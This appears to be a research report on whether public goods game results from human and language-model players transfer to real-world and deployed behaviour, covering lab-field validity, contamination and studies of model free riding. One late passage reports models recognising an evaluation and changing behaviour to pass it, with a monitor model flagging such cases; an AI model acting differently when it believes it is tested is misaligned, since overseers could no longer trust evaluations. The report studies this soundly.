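# Whether public goods game results with AI agents transfer to real-world behaviour

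## The public goods game and two questions about transfer

Economists use the public goods game to study cooperation. Each member of a group receives some money and chooses how much of it to put in a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and splits it equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player does better by free riding, which means keeping their own money while taking a share of what others put in. The same problem arises with flood defences, public broadcasting, and fisheries that stay productive only if people limit their catch.

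Researchers now also run the game with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some hope to learn about people this way, since models cost less than human volunteers. Others want to know how the models will behave once companies use them alongside people and other models. Either way, the results are of limited use unless they hold outside the game. Experimenters use the term "external validity" for how well a result holds outside the experiment.

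### Rules, payoffs and how people play

Suppose that n players each start with an endowment e, that player i contributes gᵢ, and that the experimenter multiplies the pot by r. Then:

payoff of player i = e − gᵢ + (r/n) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

A player who puts a token in the pot gets back r/n tokens, so the player loses if r is below n. The group as a whole gets back r tokens, so it gains if r is above 1. When r is between 1 and n, the game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players and two choices.

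Take four players with 20 tokens each and r = 1.6, and let each of them put in everything or nothing:

| Players who contribute all 20 | Pot after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 96 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

A player who switches from contributing everything to contributing nothing gains 12 tokens, whatever the others do. Universal free riding is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Each player then ends up with 20 tokens, instead of the 32 they would get if everyone contributed everything.

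Players who meet the game once contribute roughly half of their endowment, according to the summary of the experimental literature in Levitt and List (2007), *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* When the same game runs for several rounds, many players' contributions fall towards zero. Punishment can stop this decline. In Fehr and Gachter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, players could pay to reduce others' earnings after seeing what they had contributed, and contributions stayed up. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish, so the punishment is as puzzling under the textbook prediction as the contributions are.

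### Transfer to people and transfer to deployment

Suppose a language model puts 12 of its 20 tokens in the pot. One could claim that this shows what a human would do in the same position, or what the same model would do in real tasks. This report calls the first kind of claim transfer to people and the second transfer to deployment. Social scientists who use models in place of volunteers depend on transfer to people, and the economist John Horton has named such simulated subjects homo silicus. Transfer to deployment concerns language model agents, which are models with a role and a goal whose text output a program carries out as actions. An agent might, for instance, draw computing time from a budget it shares with other agents.

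To test transfer to people, one compares a model's choices in the game with human choices, and to test transfer to deployment, one compares them with the same model's conduct in other tasks. Success in one comparison is weak evidence of success in the other. A model may give about half of its tokens because its training data contain many papers in which people do so. Its choices would then predict those of a human sample fairly well, but that would not show what it does with a shared budget when nothing in the task resembles those papers. Some reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before they answer, free ride in the game. That makes them poor stand-ins for people, but if they also free ride in real work, the game correctly predicted their behaviour.

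Levitt and List urged caution in generalising laboratory results "both to other populations and to other situations". They wrote only about human subjects, but their warning also applies to AI agents. Applying results from AI agents to people changes the population, and applying them to deployed agents changes the situation. Using models' play in the game to predict how people behave in ordinary life requires the results to hold across both changes. Even a model that perfectly imitated laboratory subjects would reproduce any gap between how those subjects play and how people behave elsewhere. Economists have been trying to measure that gap for about twenty years.

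### How well the game predicts what people do elsewhere

Levitt and List start from a simple model in which a person's utility is U = M + W, where W is wealth and M is the moral cost or benefit of an action. M depends on how much the action harms others, how strong the social norm against it is, and how closely others are watching. Laboratory conditions tend to differ from those outside in partly predictable ways. Subjects know that somebody is recording their choices, which should make them more generous. The stakes are usually small, so being generous costs little. The subjects are volunteers, often students, and they can choose only among the actions the experimenter allows.

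Their best illustration is an experiment by List with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered higher prices, although no rule obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers on the floor of a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. The relation between price and quality mostly vanished there, except where the dealer's reputation was at stake because the buyer could have the card graded and might come back.

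Changing who can see the choice also affects behaviour in the laboratory. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In one experiment, 46% of dictators gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary conditions, compared with 16% when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List add that other experiments cast doubt on this finding. The evidence on stakes is mixed too. In one study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, but a study of trust games found that fairness mattered as much at high stakes as at low ones.

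Context may be the hardest of these to deal with, because players bring some of it with them. Experimenters can control what they call a game, and defection in a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on whether they call it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. But when anthropologists took the public goods game to the Orma, a people in Kenya, the players recognised it as a harambee, the local collection for a road or a school, and gave generously, although the instructions hadn't suggested the comparison.

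Levitt and List expect more kindness among family and close friends than among anonymous strangers in a laboratory, so laboratories need not always exaggerate it. Most of their examples show that average behaviour changes with the conditions. Whether the people who give most in a game also give most outside it is a separate question, and Levitt and List had less evidence on it. They cite one comparison, by Laury and Taylor, that found little correlation between altruism in a public goods game and donations to a tree-planting organisation.

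Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, tested this second question much more systematically. They brought volunteers to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about good deeds they had done in the past. On the second, they played seven games for money, once each, including a public goods game in which four players had £10 each and money put in the pot was doubled. On the third, they did an unrelated task and collected their £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change. On the way out, they met a research assistant who made one of five requests: help with two bulky boxes, the use of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

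A 2015 working paper, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, gives the results for the 363 participants. In the public goods game, 21% gave nothing, 21% gave everything and 13% gave exactly half. Outside the lab, 88% carried the boxes, 70% lent their phone, and between a third and three fifths gave money, depending on the cause. Choices in the games were almost unrelated to these behaviours. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published article, reports one significant correlation out of forty, when about two would be expected by chance, and none after correction for multiple tests. Contributions in the public goods game did not correlate significantly with any field behaviour. They did correlate with the questionnaire, but at less than 0.2.

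In the working paper, decisions in the different games correlated with one another, in some cases above 0.4, so the games were measuring something stable about the players, but it did not show up in their behaviour outside the lab. Each participant met only one of the five requests, which left between 44 and 73 people per situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the experiment would probably have caught a strong link but could easily have missed a weak one.

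The wider literature suggests a weak link between how people play in games and how they behave in the field. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) also reviews earlier studies that observed the same people in both settings. In those studies, 39.7% of the lab-field correlations were statistically significant and the average correlation was 0.14. On average, then, a person's play accounts for about 2% of the variation in field behaviour (0.14 squared). Even this may be an overestimate, because studies that find a correlation are easier to publish than studies that do not. The figures cover several games, not just the public goods game.

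Some of the field studies did find a connection, and two of the best known used a public goods game. Rustagi and colleagues (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a forest together. They used the game to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and conditional cooperators put more effort into patrolling against overuse. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied Brazilian fishers who live off open-access fishing grounds. Fishers who contributed more in the game exploited the grounds less, as did those who were more patient in a separate experiment. Patience did not predict contributions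 in the game, which makes sense because the game has no future catch to protect.

These are correlations, and in the Ethiopian case the cause could run the other way, because years of successful management may teach people to cooperate. Still, both studies probably found a correlation because the field behaviour was itself a social dilemma, mattered to the players' livelihoods and had built up over a long time. A single request for spare change outside a university building has none of these features.

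Later experiments support this reading, though with other games. In *Bridging the gap*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez made a dictator game more and more like being approached by a charity collector. The recipient became someone in real need, the players had to earn the money first, and they met the person asking face to face. The game's correlation with actual donations to a collector rose sharply, but its correlation with interest in volunteering, which the changes did not imitate, did not rise. A companion study, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), followed people's everyday helpfulness for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games correlated poorly with single acts and substantially better with behaviour added up over many days. Part of the gap between games and everyday behaviour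 therefore comes from comparing one noisy choice with another.

Researchers also haven't agreed on what the games should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers in leading economics journals and found that they linked their games to 46 different field settings. With so many settings to choose from, a researcher can dismiss a missing correlation as irrelevant to the game and explain a positive one with an analogy made up afterwards. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla call the issue of external validity "largely unresolved".

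Not every economist thinks these games need to predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List in a chapter of the *Handbook of experimental economic methodology*, and Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, summarise his case. He held that the features Levitt and List worry about matter less than they suggest, that experimenters can change most of them if necessary, and that there was no evidence of results failing to carry over when a laboratory experiment had been designed to mirror a particular setting. He also distinguished a policy view of experiments, which needs results that carry over to the place where a policy would apply, from a science view, which seeks general principles and does not need this. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered that strong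 conclusions would have to wait for more field experiments that bridge the laboratory and real-world settings.

Kessler and Vesterlund do not go as far as Camerer. They think external validity matters under the science view too, because a general principle that held only in the laboratory would be a strange one. But they require only the direction of an effect to carry over, which is much less demanding than requiring its size to. The size carries over only if the effect is the same whatever else differs between the two settings, while the direction carries over as long as nothing in the new setting reverses it. By this standard, it is reasonable to expect that punishing free riders will raise contributions outside the laboratory too, but not that people will give away half of their money there. Levitt and List largely agree, so the dispute is smaller than it looks.

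This defence works for comparisons between treatments, but less well for comparisons between players, which produced the correlation of 0.14. Research on language models makes both kinds of comparison. A researcher who finds that a rule change raises a model's contributions, and expects a change in the same direction in a real task, is making the kind of inference that Kessler and Vesterlund defend. Ranking models from generous to selfish by their play, and expecting the ranking to hold in deployment, relies on models behaving consistently across situations. That consistency is weak in people, and researchers should not assume it in models without measuring it.

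## Experiments that use language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers who replace human players with language models can run thousands of games in an afternoon for a few dollars. But they can learn about people this way only if there is a reason for the models to play as people do.

### The argument for homo silicus

Economists have long reasoned about an imaginary person, homo economicus. They give him money, information and preferences, and work out what he would do in a given situation. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026; first draft 2023) proposes using a language model in the same way, except that the researcher runs the scenario instead of solving equations.

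Researchers expect human-like answers because of how the models are trained. A model first learns to predict text, much of which shows people bargaining, shopping and explaining their decisions. This training rewards it for getting the probabilities of different continuations right, so in principle it learns the range of human responses as well as the typical one. The text also includes most of published social science. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, which lets a researcher assign it a role, such as a player who cares only about fairness.

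One objection is that text records what people say, while economists put more trust in what people do. Horton and his co-authors reply that the internet also contains records of purchases and ratings, and many passages where people candidly explain how they would negotiate. The reply is weaker for free riding, which people have some reason not to write about.

Horton and colleagues liken simulation to economic theory, although it looks like an experiment. An economist who wonders why large firms pay more builds a toy model, sees what it predicts and then looks for data. A simulation can likewise suggest a mechanism or show that the wording of a question matters. Claims about people "will still require empirical confirmation". In a footnote, they set aside the study of models for their own sake, so their argument concerns whether results transfer to people and does not support transfer to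 deployed AI agents.

Their five experiments cover the fairness of price rises, the division of money between two people, bias towards the status quo, the valuation of gambles, and hiring under a minimum wage. None is a public goods game, though the division of money is the closest to one. In that experiment, models with no assigned role made choices that differed considerably from those of the original human subjects and from one another. Llama-3-70B tended to choose selfishly, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the option with the larger combined payoff.

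The researchers then created selfish, fair and efficiency-minded players and looked for the mixture that best fitted the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best fit was 53% selfish, 37% efficiency-minded and 10% fair. In two-stage games that they had not used for the fitting, these mixtures roughly halved the models' mean squared error, from 0.182 to 0.094. This supports using models after fitting them to human data, but not without that step.

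### Simulated public goods games

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, did simulate the public goods game. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a program that gives each agent a biography, a memory and rooms to move between. The players went one at a time to a side room, told a moderator agent how much they would contribute, and came back. The pot was multiplied by 1.6. The researchers tried three treatments whose effects on people they knew from published experiments:

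| Treatment | Effect on people | Effect on simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| Calling it the "Teamwork Game" or the "Taxation Game" | 60% of the endowment against 40% | More than 60% against less than 40% |
| Letting players know what others contribute | 6 percentage points more | About 25 points more (60% against 35%) |
| Giving three players $20, $50 and $80 instead of equal sums | The player with $80 gives much less | The player with $80 gives 44% instead of 63% |

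All three effects went in the right direction, but the effect of transparency was about four times too large. The samples were small, with five games in each transparency condition.

Kessler and Vesterlund require only that the direction of an effect carry over, and by that standard the simulation did well. But a model that responds to every cue in the direction the cue suggests would also get these directions right, and it would respond to cues that don't affect people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Both figures are the upper ends of a range across models, but if a simulation finds an effect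 about as often when people show none as when they show one, its result is very weak evidence that people would show the effect too.

Sreedhar and her co-authors also tested whether agents would do things they hadn't been given as options. They set up a classroom with a professor, three students and a policy on late homework. When everyone shared one room, no student suggested cheating. When the researchers added a work room that the professor never entered, some students did. No student suggested cheating when late work carried no penalty. Students suggested it most often when the professor refused late work and they had both a midterm and an especially hard assignment. In another scenario, shoppers with a child mostly still returned their shopping carts until the prompt specified that the child was five months old.

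These changes are sensible, since students are unlikely to plot in front of their professor. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for and adjusted the scenario until it appeared. Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that if every scenario needs its own added mechanism, a simulation will produce only what its designers already expect. They hope that private communication and clear stakes will be general requirements, though two scenarios are too few to tell.

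Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) turned this kind of adjustment into an explicit method in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. They started with a bare GPT-4o agent and added components until the agents reproduced a published result. Each component was an extra question for the model to answer before it acted. In an experiment on punishing selfish strangers, the bare agents punished every time. Agents varied in whether they punished, as people do, only once they were given personalities. A further component had the agents consider what kind of person their partner was.

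With both additions, the agents also reproduced a finding from a public goods game that contributions rise when players can gossip about one another. The agents reproduced a second finding, that people contribute still more when they can also vote to exclude someone, only after the researchers added a question about the best strategy for long-term earnings. The researchers then used the agents to predict that a discussion before each round would raise contributions further, which the original experiment had not tested. Such a prediction can test the agents better than the replications do, because nobody could have adjusted the agents to fit the answer, but people must first play the same game.

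### Similar averages from different players

So far the comparisons have been between averages. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) goes further, using round-by-round data from a large experiment in which people on a network played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. One network was a regular grid of 625 positions with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 positions with between 2 and 16 neighbours. The researchers put language model agents in the same positions. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and players earned nothing otherwise. The prompts called the choices "green" and "brown" so that a model would be less likely to recognise the game.

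Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cooperated at very different rates. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human data, so the rest of the study used it. It reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. Like the people, it cooperated at similar rates on both networks, although its average on the grid was 29%, against 37% for the people.

Individual agents resembled individual people much less closely. On the grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.17 among people and 0.07 among agents, so the agents lacked the human mixture of frequent cooperators and frequent defectors. On the irregular network, the standard deviations were close, at 0.16 among people and 0.15 among agents. Even there, identical players who chose at random, cooperating at the average human rate, would have matched the human distribution better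 than the agents did.

The agents also reacted differently from people to their neighbours' choices. People's chance of cooperating varied roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, with one line for players who had just cooperated themselves and another for those who had just defected. The agents' responses were often steeper, and on the grid, the line for agents that had just defected sloped in the opposite direction from people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some other results closer to those of people, but not this one.

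Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that a model may be good enough to forecast a total under familiar conditions and still be unsuitable for predicting the effect of an intervention, which depends on how individuals respond. The agents got conditional cooperation wrong, and in Ethiopia conditional cooperation was associated with healthier forests. The match in totals is also less impressive because the researchers had chosen the model from nine for its closeness to the human average.

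In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found a similar mismatch in the public goods game itself. Teo had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, play a ten-round game with four players. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the human comparison data, but rose slightly on average for models of every size. When Teo asked the largest model how much it would give if the others gave a stated amount, its answer rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. The model could describe how a conditional cooperator would respond, but its contributions during play did not show the decline that conditional cooperation helps to produce in people.

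The five-round games that Sreedhar and her co-authors ran look much the same. Contributions fell from 75% of players' endowment to 55% in the "Teamwork Game" and rose from 30% to 45% in the "Taxation Game". The researchers interpret this as the effect of the name wearing off, which is plausible. But the average of the two groups hardly moved (52.5% to 50%), whereas falling contributions are among the most familiar results when people play the game.

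Teo suspects that the models retrieve a style of play for a type of game rather than working out what to do in a given round. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as theory predicts. But it generally did not cut its contribution in the last round, even when told in the prompt that the round was the last. A small model that reasons poorly might behave the same way, so the result doesn't establish retrieval, but it raises the question of what text the models were trained on.

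### Contamination

If a model's training data includes the experiment or writing about it, the model may recall an answer instead of making a choice. This problem, called contamination, is a serious possibility with the public goods game because so many papers and textbooks describe it. A prompt that gives four players 20 tokens each and multiplies the pot by 1.6 has enough detail to identify the game, even without naming it.

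The model might then reproduce the human average of about half, answer "10", and appear human. It might instead reproduce the textbook equilibrium, answer "0", and appear selfish. Or it might reproduce no particular result, but recognise the task as a cooperation experiment and make the kind of choice that usually appears in writing about such experiments. This last case is the hardest to detect, because the answer need not match any published number. Renaming the choices "green" and "brown" only partly helps, because the payoffs are also recognisable.

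Horton and his co-authors answer the objection about memorisation by comparing two students of game theory. The bad student has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, and gives that answer in the exam even if the payoffs have changed. The good student also relies on memory, but has memorised what a Nash equilibrium is and can find one in an unfamiliar game. If the published findings about people are correct, a model that has absorbed them and can apply them to new cases should be a better stand-in for people. The co-authors add that the models departed from the human results in the dictator games, which were almost certainly in their training data, so they were not simply repeating what they had read. That is a fair point about memorisation, but it depends on the models having failed to play like people.

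In the public goods game, a change to the multiplier can tell the two students apart. Keep four players and multiply the pot by 6 instead of 1.6. Each token now returns 6/4 = 1.5 tokens to the player who gave it, so contributing everything is best for the player as well as the group, and there is no dilemma left. If the prompt tells a model to earn as much as it can and the model still keeps everything, it is reciting the answer to a different game. (The prompt has to state that goal, because a player who only wanted to finish ahead of the others would still keep everything.)

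A model that contributes everything at a multiplier of 6 may be responding to the payoffs, or it may be repeating the idea that cooperation is good. Lowering the multiplier to 0.8 helps distinguish these explanations. The group then gets back less than it puts in, so even a player who cares equally about everyone should keep the money. A model that still gives half is probably repeating a familiar pattern from descriptions of these games. Contributing at 6 and keeping the money at 0.8 would show that a model responds to the payoffs, but researchers would need people to play the altered games too to learn whether it plays like a person.

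Sreedhar and her co-authors also tested whether an effect from another game would carry over. In an earlier experiment, reading sentences such as "we are family" or "I want to profit" had changed how generous people were in the solidarity game. The researchers knew of no study that had used such sentences in a public goods game. They gave half the simulated players biographies saying that they had read the friendly sentences, and the other half biographies saying that they had read the commercial ones. The first group contributed about 65% and the second about 30%. The researchers conclude that the models are not just repeating results from earlier papers.

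The result shows generalisation, but it does not rule out contamination, because the solidarity game experiment was published in 2013, and so was the research on fading effects used for the five-round games. A model could have learned from its training data that such sentences make people generous and applied this to a new game. It may not have needed that knowledge, since telling a player that it has just read "I want to profit" is close to telling it to seek profit.

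### Tests on unfamiliar games

A cleaner approach uses games that are unlikely to be in the models' training data. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) used the little-known 11–20 game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, but 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on, so a player's choice suggests how many steps ahead they are thinking. Most people ask for 17, 18 or 19. Gao's team ran eight models 1,000 times each. Most models usually chose 19 or 20, and the choices of all eight differed significantly from people's.

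Earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, a famous game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. To test whether memory could explain the difference between these results and those from the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues asked the models to reproduce the instructions of both games. The models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game.

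This fits the idea that models behave like people mainly where their training data describes human behaviour, but doesn't prove it. A model's ability to reproduce a game's instructions shows that the game was in its training data, not that its choices came from memory. Some of the models also misinterpreted the simple rules of the 11–20 game, responding as if the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. The team collected its data in early 2024, and the far more capable models released since then may not make this error.

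Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, started from the same game and the same failure. GPT-4o on its own asked for 19 shekels in 87% of runs. They wrote roles describing how many steps ahead a player thinks, and fitted a mixture of these roles to the original human choices. For comparison, they also fitted agents that each always picked one number, which guaranteed a perfect match to the original data. When the rules changed, these agents mostly failed to predict human choices, while the mixture of reasoning roles still predicted them fairly well.

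They then combined rule changes to create 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. No one had published results for these games, so the agents had no specific results to recall, and because the draw was random, the findings apply to the whole set. The agents, created months earlier, gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o gave them, and 1.38 times the probability from the Nash equilibrium.

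This is good evidence that simulated players can predict people in situations they have not read about. It is also evidence against the common practice of using a model without fitting it, since the unfitted model did worse. The result may not extend to cooperation, though, because Manning and Horton fitted their agents to a game about outguessing an opponent. The public goods game appears in their paper only as an illustration, with three players who have $5 each and a pot multiplied by three. In that version, a player gets back exactly one dollar for each dollar contributed, so contributing costs nothing and there is no social dilemma.

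Few researchers test their simulations this way. Hullman and her co-authors cite a review in which only one of 53 studies comparing models with people used novel scenarios. They also say that researchers can simply substitute models for people only if the scenarios were not in the training data. Outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models because the developers keep the data private. One way around this is to draw test games at random from a defined set, as Manning and Horton did.

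The model's errors must also be unrelated to what the researcher is studying, and high accuracy does not guarantee that. In one demonstration, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet when researchers used its labels in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In the game-name experiment, the errors varied with the name. The simulated players gave too much in the "Teamwork Game" and too little in the "Taxation Game", so their errors would partly cancel in an overall average but add up in the difference between the two games.

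Hullman and colleagues think simulations that don't meet these conditions can still be useful for exploratory work, such as choosing which version of an experiment to run. For firm conclusions about people, they recommend having people play some of the games, measuring how far the model's answers differ from theirs, and using that difference to correct the model's other answers. The better the model predicts people's answers, the fewer human players are needed.

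## Experiments that change the wording, the setting or the model

To predict how deployed agents will behave, researchers need to know whether a model that cooperates in one version of a game still does so when the wording or the setting changes, and whether the model that replaces it does too. They don't need human players for this.

### Reasoning models that free ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups. Both groups multiplied their members' contributions by 1.6, but only one let members reward or punish each other afterwards. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost one token and took three from the recipient. The prompts gave the rules and recent results and set no explicit goal,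 although one asked the agent to think about "the best strategy".

| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Pattern over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% | Rises |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% | Rises |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% | Rises |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% | Rises |
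| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | Swings |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | Stays put |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | Stays put |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | Swings |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | Falls |

The team based its design on an experiment in which people gave 18.3 tokens on average, and only Llama matched that. The human players also punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

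One o1-mini agent illustrates the decline. It began in the group with sanctions and gave 10 tokens. After other agents punished it, it moved to the group without sanctions and gave nothing, writing in its reasoning that this maximised its own payoff.

The paper's title overstates its results. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly gave around half its tokens, which is hardly free riding, and its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. The two o1 models did most of the heavy free riding. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, because those models were expensive.

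A large contribution is also not always cooperative in this design, because an agent that is alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes. One o1-preview agent planned to contribute all 20 tokens for this reason.

To check whether the wording mattered, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented the same game to Llama and o1-mini as a story about neighbours investing in a community project. Llama's average contribution barely changed, from 18.71 to 18.79 tokens, but the share of o1-mini's contributions that counted as free riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The researchers conclude that the story did not significantly change either model's core behaviour.

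That conclusion is hard to accept or reject for o1-mini because they ran the story only once. Their other single-run checks suggest that chance can make a large difference. When they raised the multiplier to 2.5, which reduces what a player loses on each token given, o1-mini gave 1.4 tokens, compared with 4.0 at a multiplier of 1.2. The story also kept the payoff formula, so it changed the vocabulary more than the task.

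### Newer models, and a different instruction

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Guzman Piedrahita, later tested newer models in *CoopEval*. They used four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When the models played a game only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B almost always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so with its reasoning switched on or off, and Qwen3-30B is not a reasoning model. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which free rode in roughly 80% of cases in the public goods game but cooperated about half the time in the other three.

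The contrast between reasoning and conventional models did not hold in the next generation. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

However, the prompts had also changed. *CoopEval* instructed each model to maximise its own points, and its basic games had only one round and no sanctions. GPT-4o never free rode in the 2025 experiment but usually did in *CoopEval*'s public goods game. The two studies used different releases of GPT-4o, only about three months apart, so most of the difference probably comes from the task. The task may also explain some of the newer models' defection.

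A model told to maximise its own points is following its instructions when it defects. The same models cooperated far more when the rules rewarded cooperation. In one version, players proposed contracts under which they would pay each other depending on their actions, voted on the proposals, and could then accept the winning contract. The average payoff rose from 0.07 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

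### The same dilemma as a story and as numbers

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, varied the presentation much more thoroughly. They started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involved several parties whose choices affect one another, and matched each with whichever of six classic two-player games fitted it, producing 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game.

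For each pair, GPT-5.1 wrote a story of about 300 words from each player's point of view, with payoffs between −10 and 10. It then scored the stories for realism and how well they fitted the game, and the researchers kept the 1,535 scenarios that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. Two people who sorted 30 of them by game agreed on 26, and a program found the right order of payoffs in all but five of the full set.

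In one of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must choose between accepting limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment. Each of the 15 models answered separately for the two sides, and the researchers combined its answers into an outcome.

One study presented the games as a story, as a story with the payoffs added, and as payoffs alone. With the story, both sides cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and both defected in 32%. Mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium in that game. With payoffs alone, the models reached the equilibrium about 91% of the time.

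Adding the payoffs to the story had a smaller effect in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In chicken, each side does best by being aggressive while the other backs down, but both do worst if neither backs down. Across the two games, the share of socially optimal outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, fell by 10.6 percentage points, and the share of equilibrium outcomes rose by 7.7 points.

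Most of this drop came from Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 models, which each reached socially optimal outcomes 15 to 30 points less often. The rate hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model with a steady rate isn't necessarily cooperative. With the story alone, both sides cooperated in 84% of the prisoner's dilemmas for Llama 3.3 70B, but in only 9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

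A model that gives some weight to civilians has a reason to cooperate in the story that it lacks when it sees only the payoffs. An arms race endangers civilians, but the payoff table leaves them out. Bare payoffs also look like a textbook exercise, so contamination may push models towards the textbook answer. The version with both story and payoffs keeps the civilians, so the drop of 10.6 points is a cleaner measure of the effect of a game theory reminder.

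A little advice in the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt included a respected mediator's recommendation to take the action that was best for the two sides together, socially optimal outcomes rose by 31 points on average across six models. In chicken, both sides received a message that the other intended to back down. The best reply to such a message is to be aggressive, and the share of games in which neither side backed down, the worst joint outcome, rose from 6% to 26%.

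Models can also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search 2,666 reasoning records from ten models for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass it. Sonnet 5 flagged nine records, or 0.34%. The models may still have recognised a test without writing so, and for five of the ten, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning.

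Even with realistic stories, these experiments are very different from deployment. Each game has two players and one round, and the model acts as an adviser that reads a page of text and picks one of two options. It controls no budget and gets no feedback on the consequences. Cobben and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to public goods games, because these involve the same conflict between individual and group interests, but they did not test this.

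Such findings can also go out of date quickly. The same researchers found that mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 44% with GPT-5.1 to 59% with GPT-5.2. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if the other side does too, mutual cooperation fell from 55% to 31%. By the time the researchers wanted to repeat their tests, the providers had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

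### Models that react to each other

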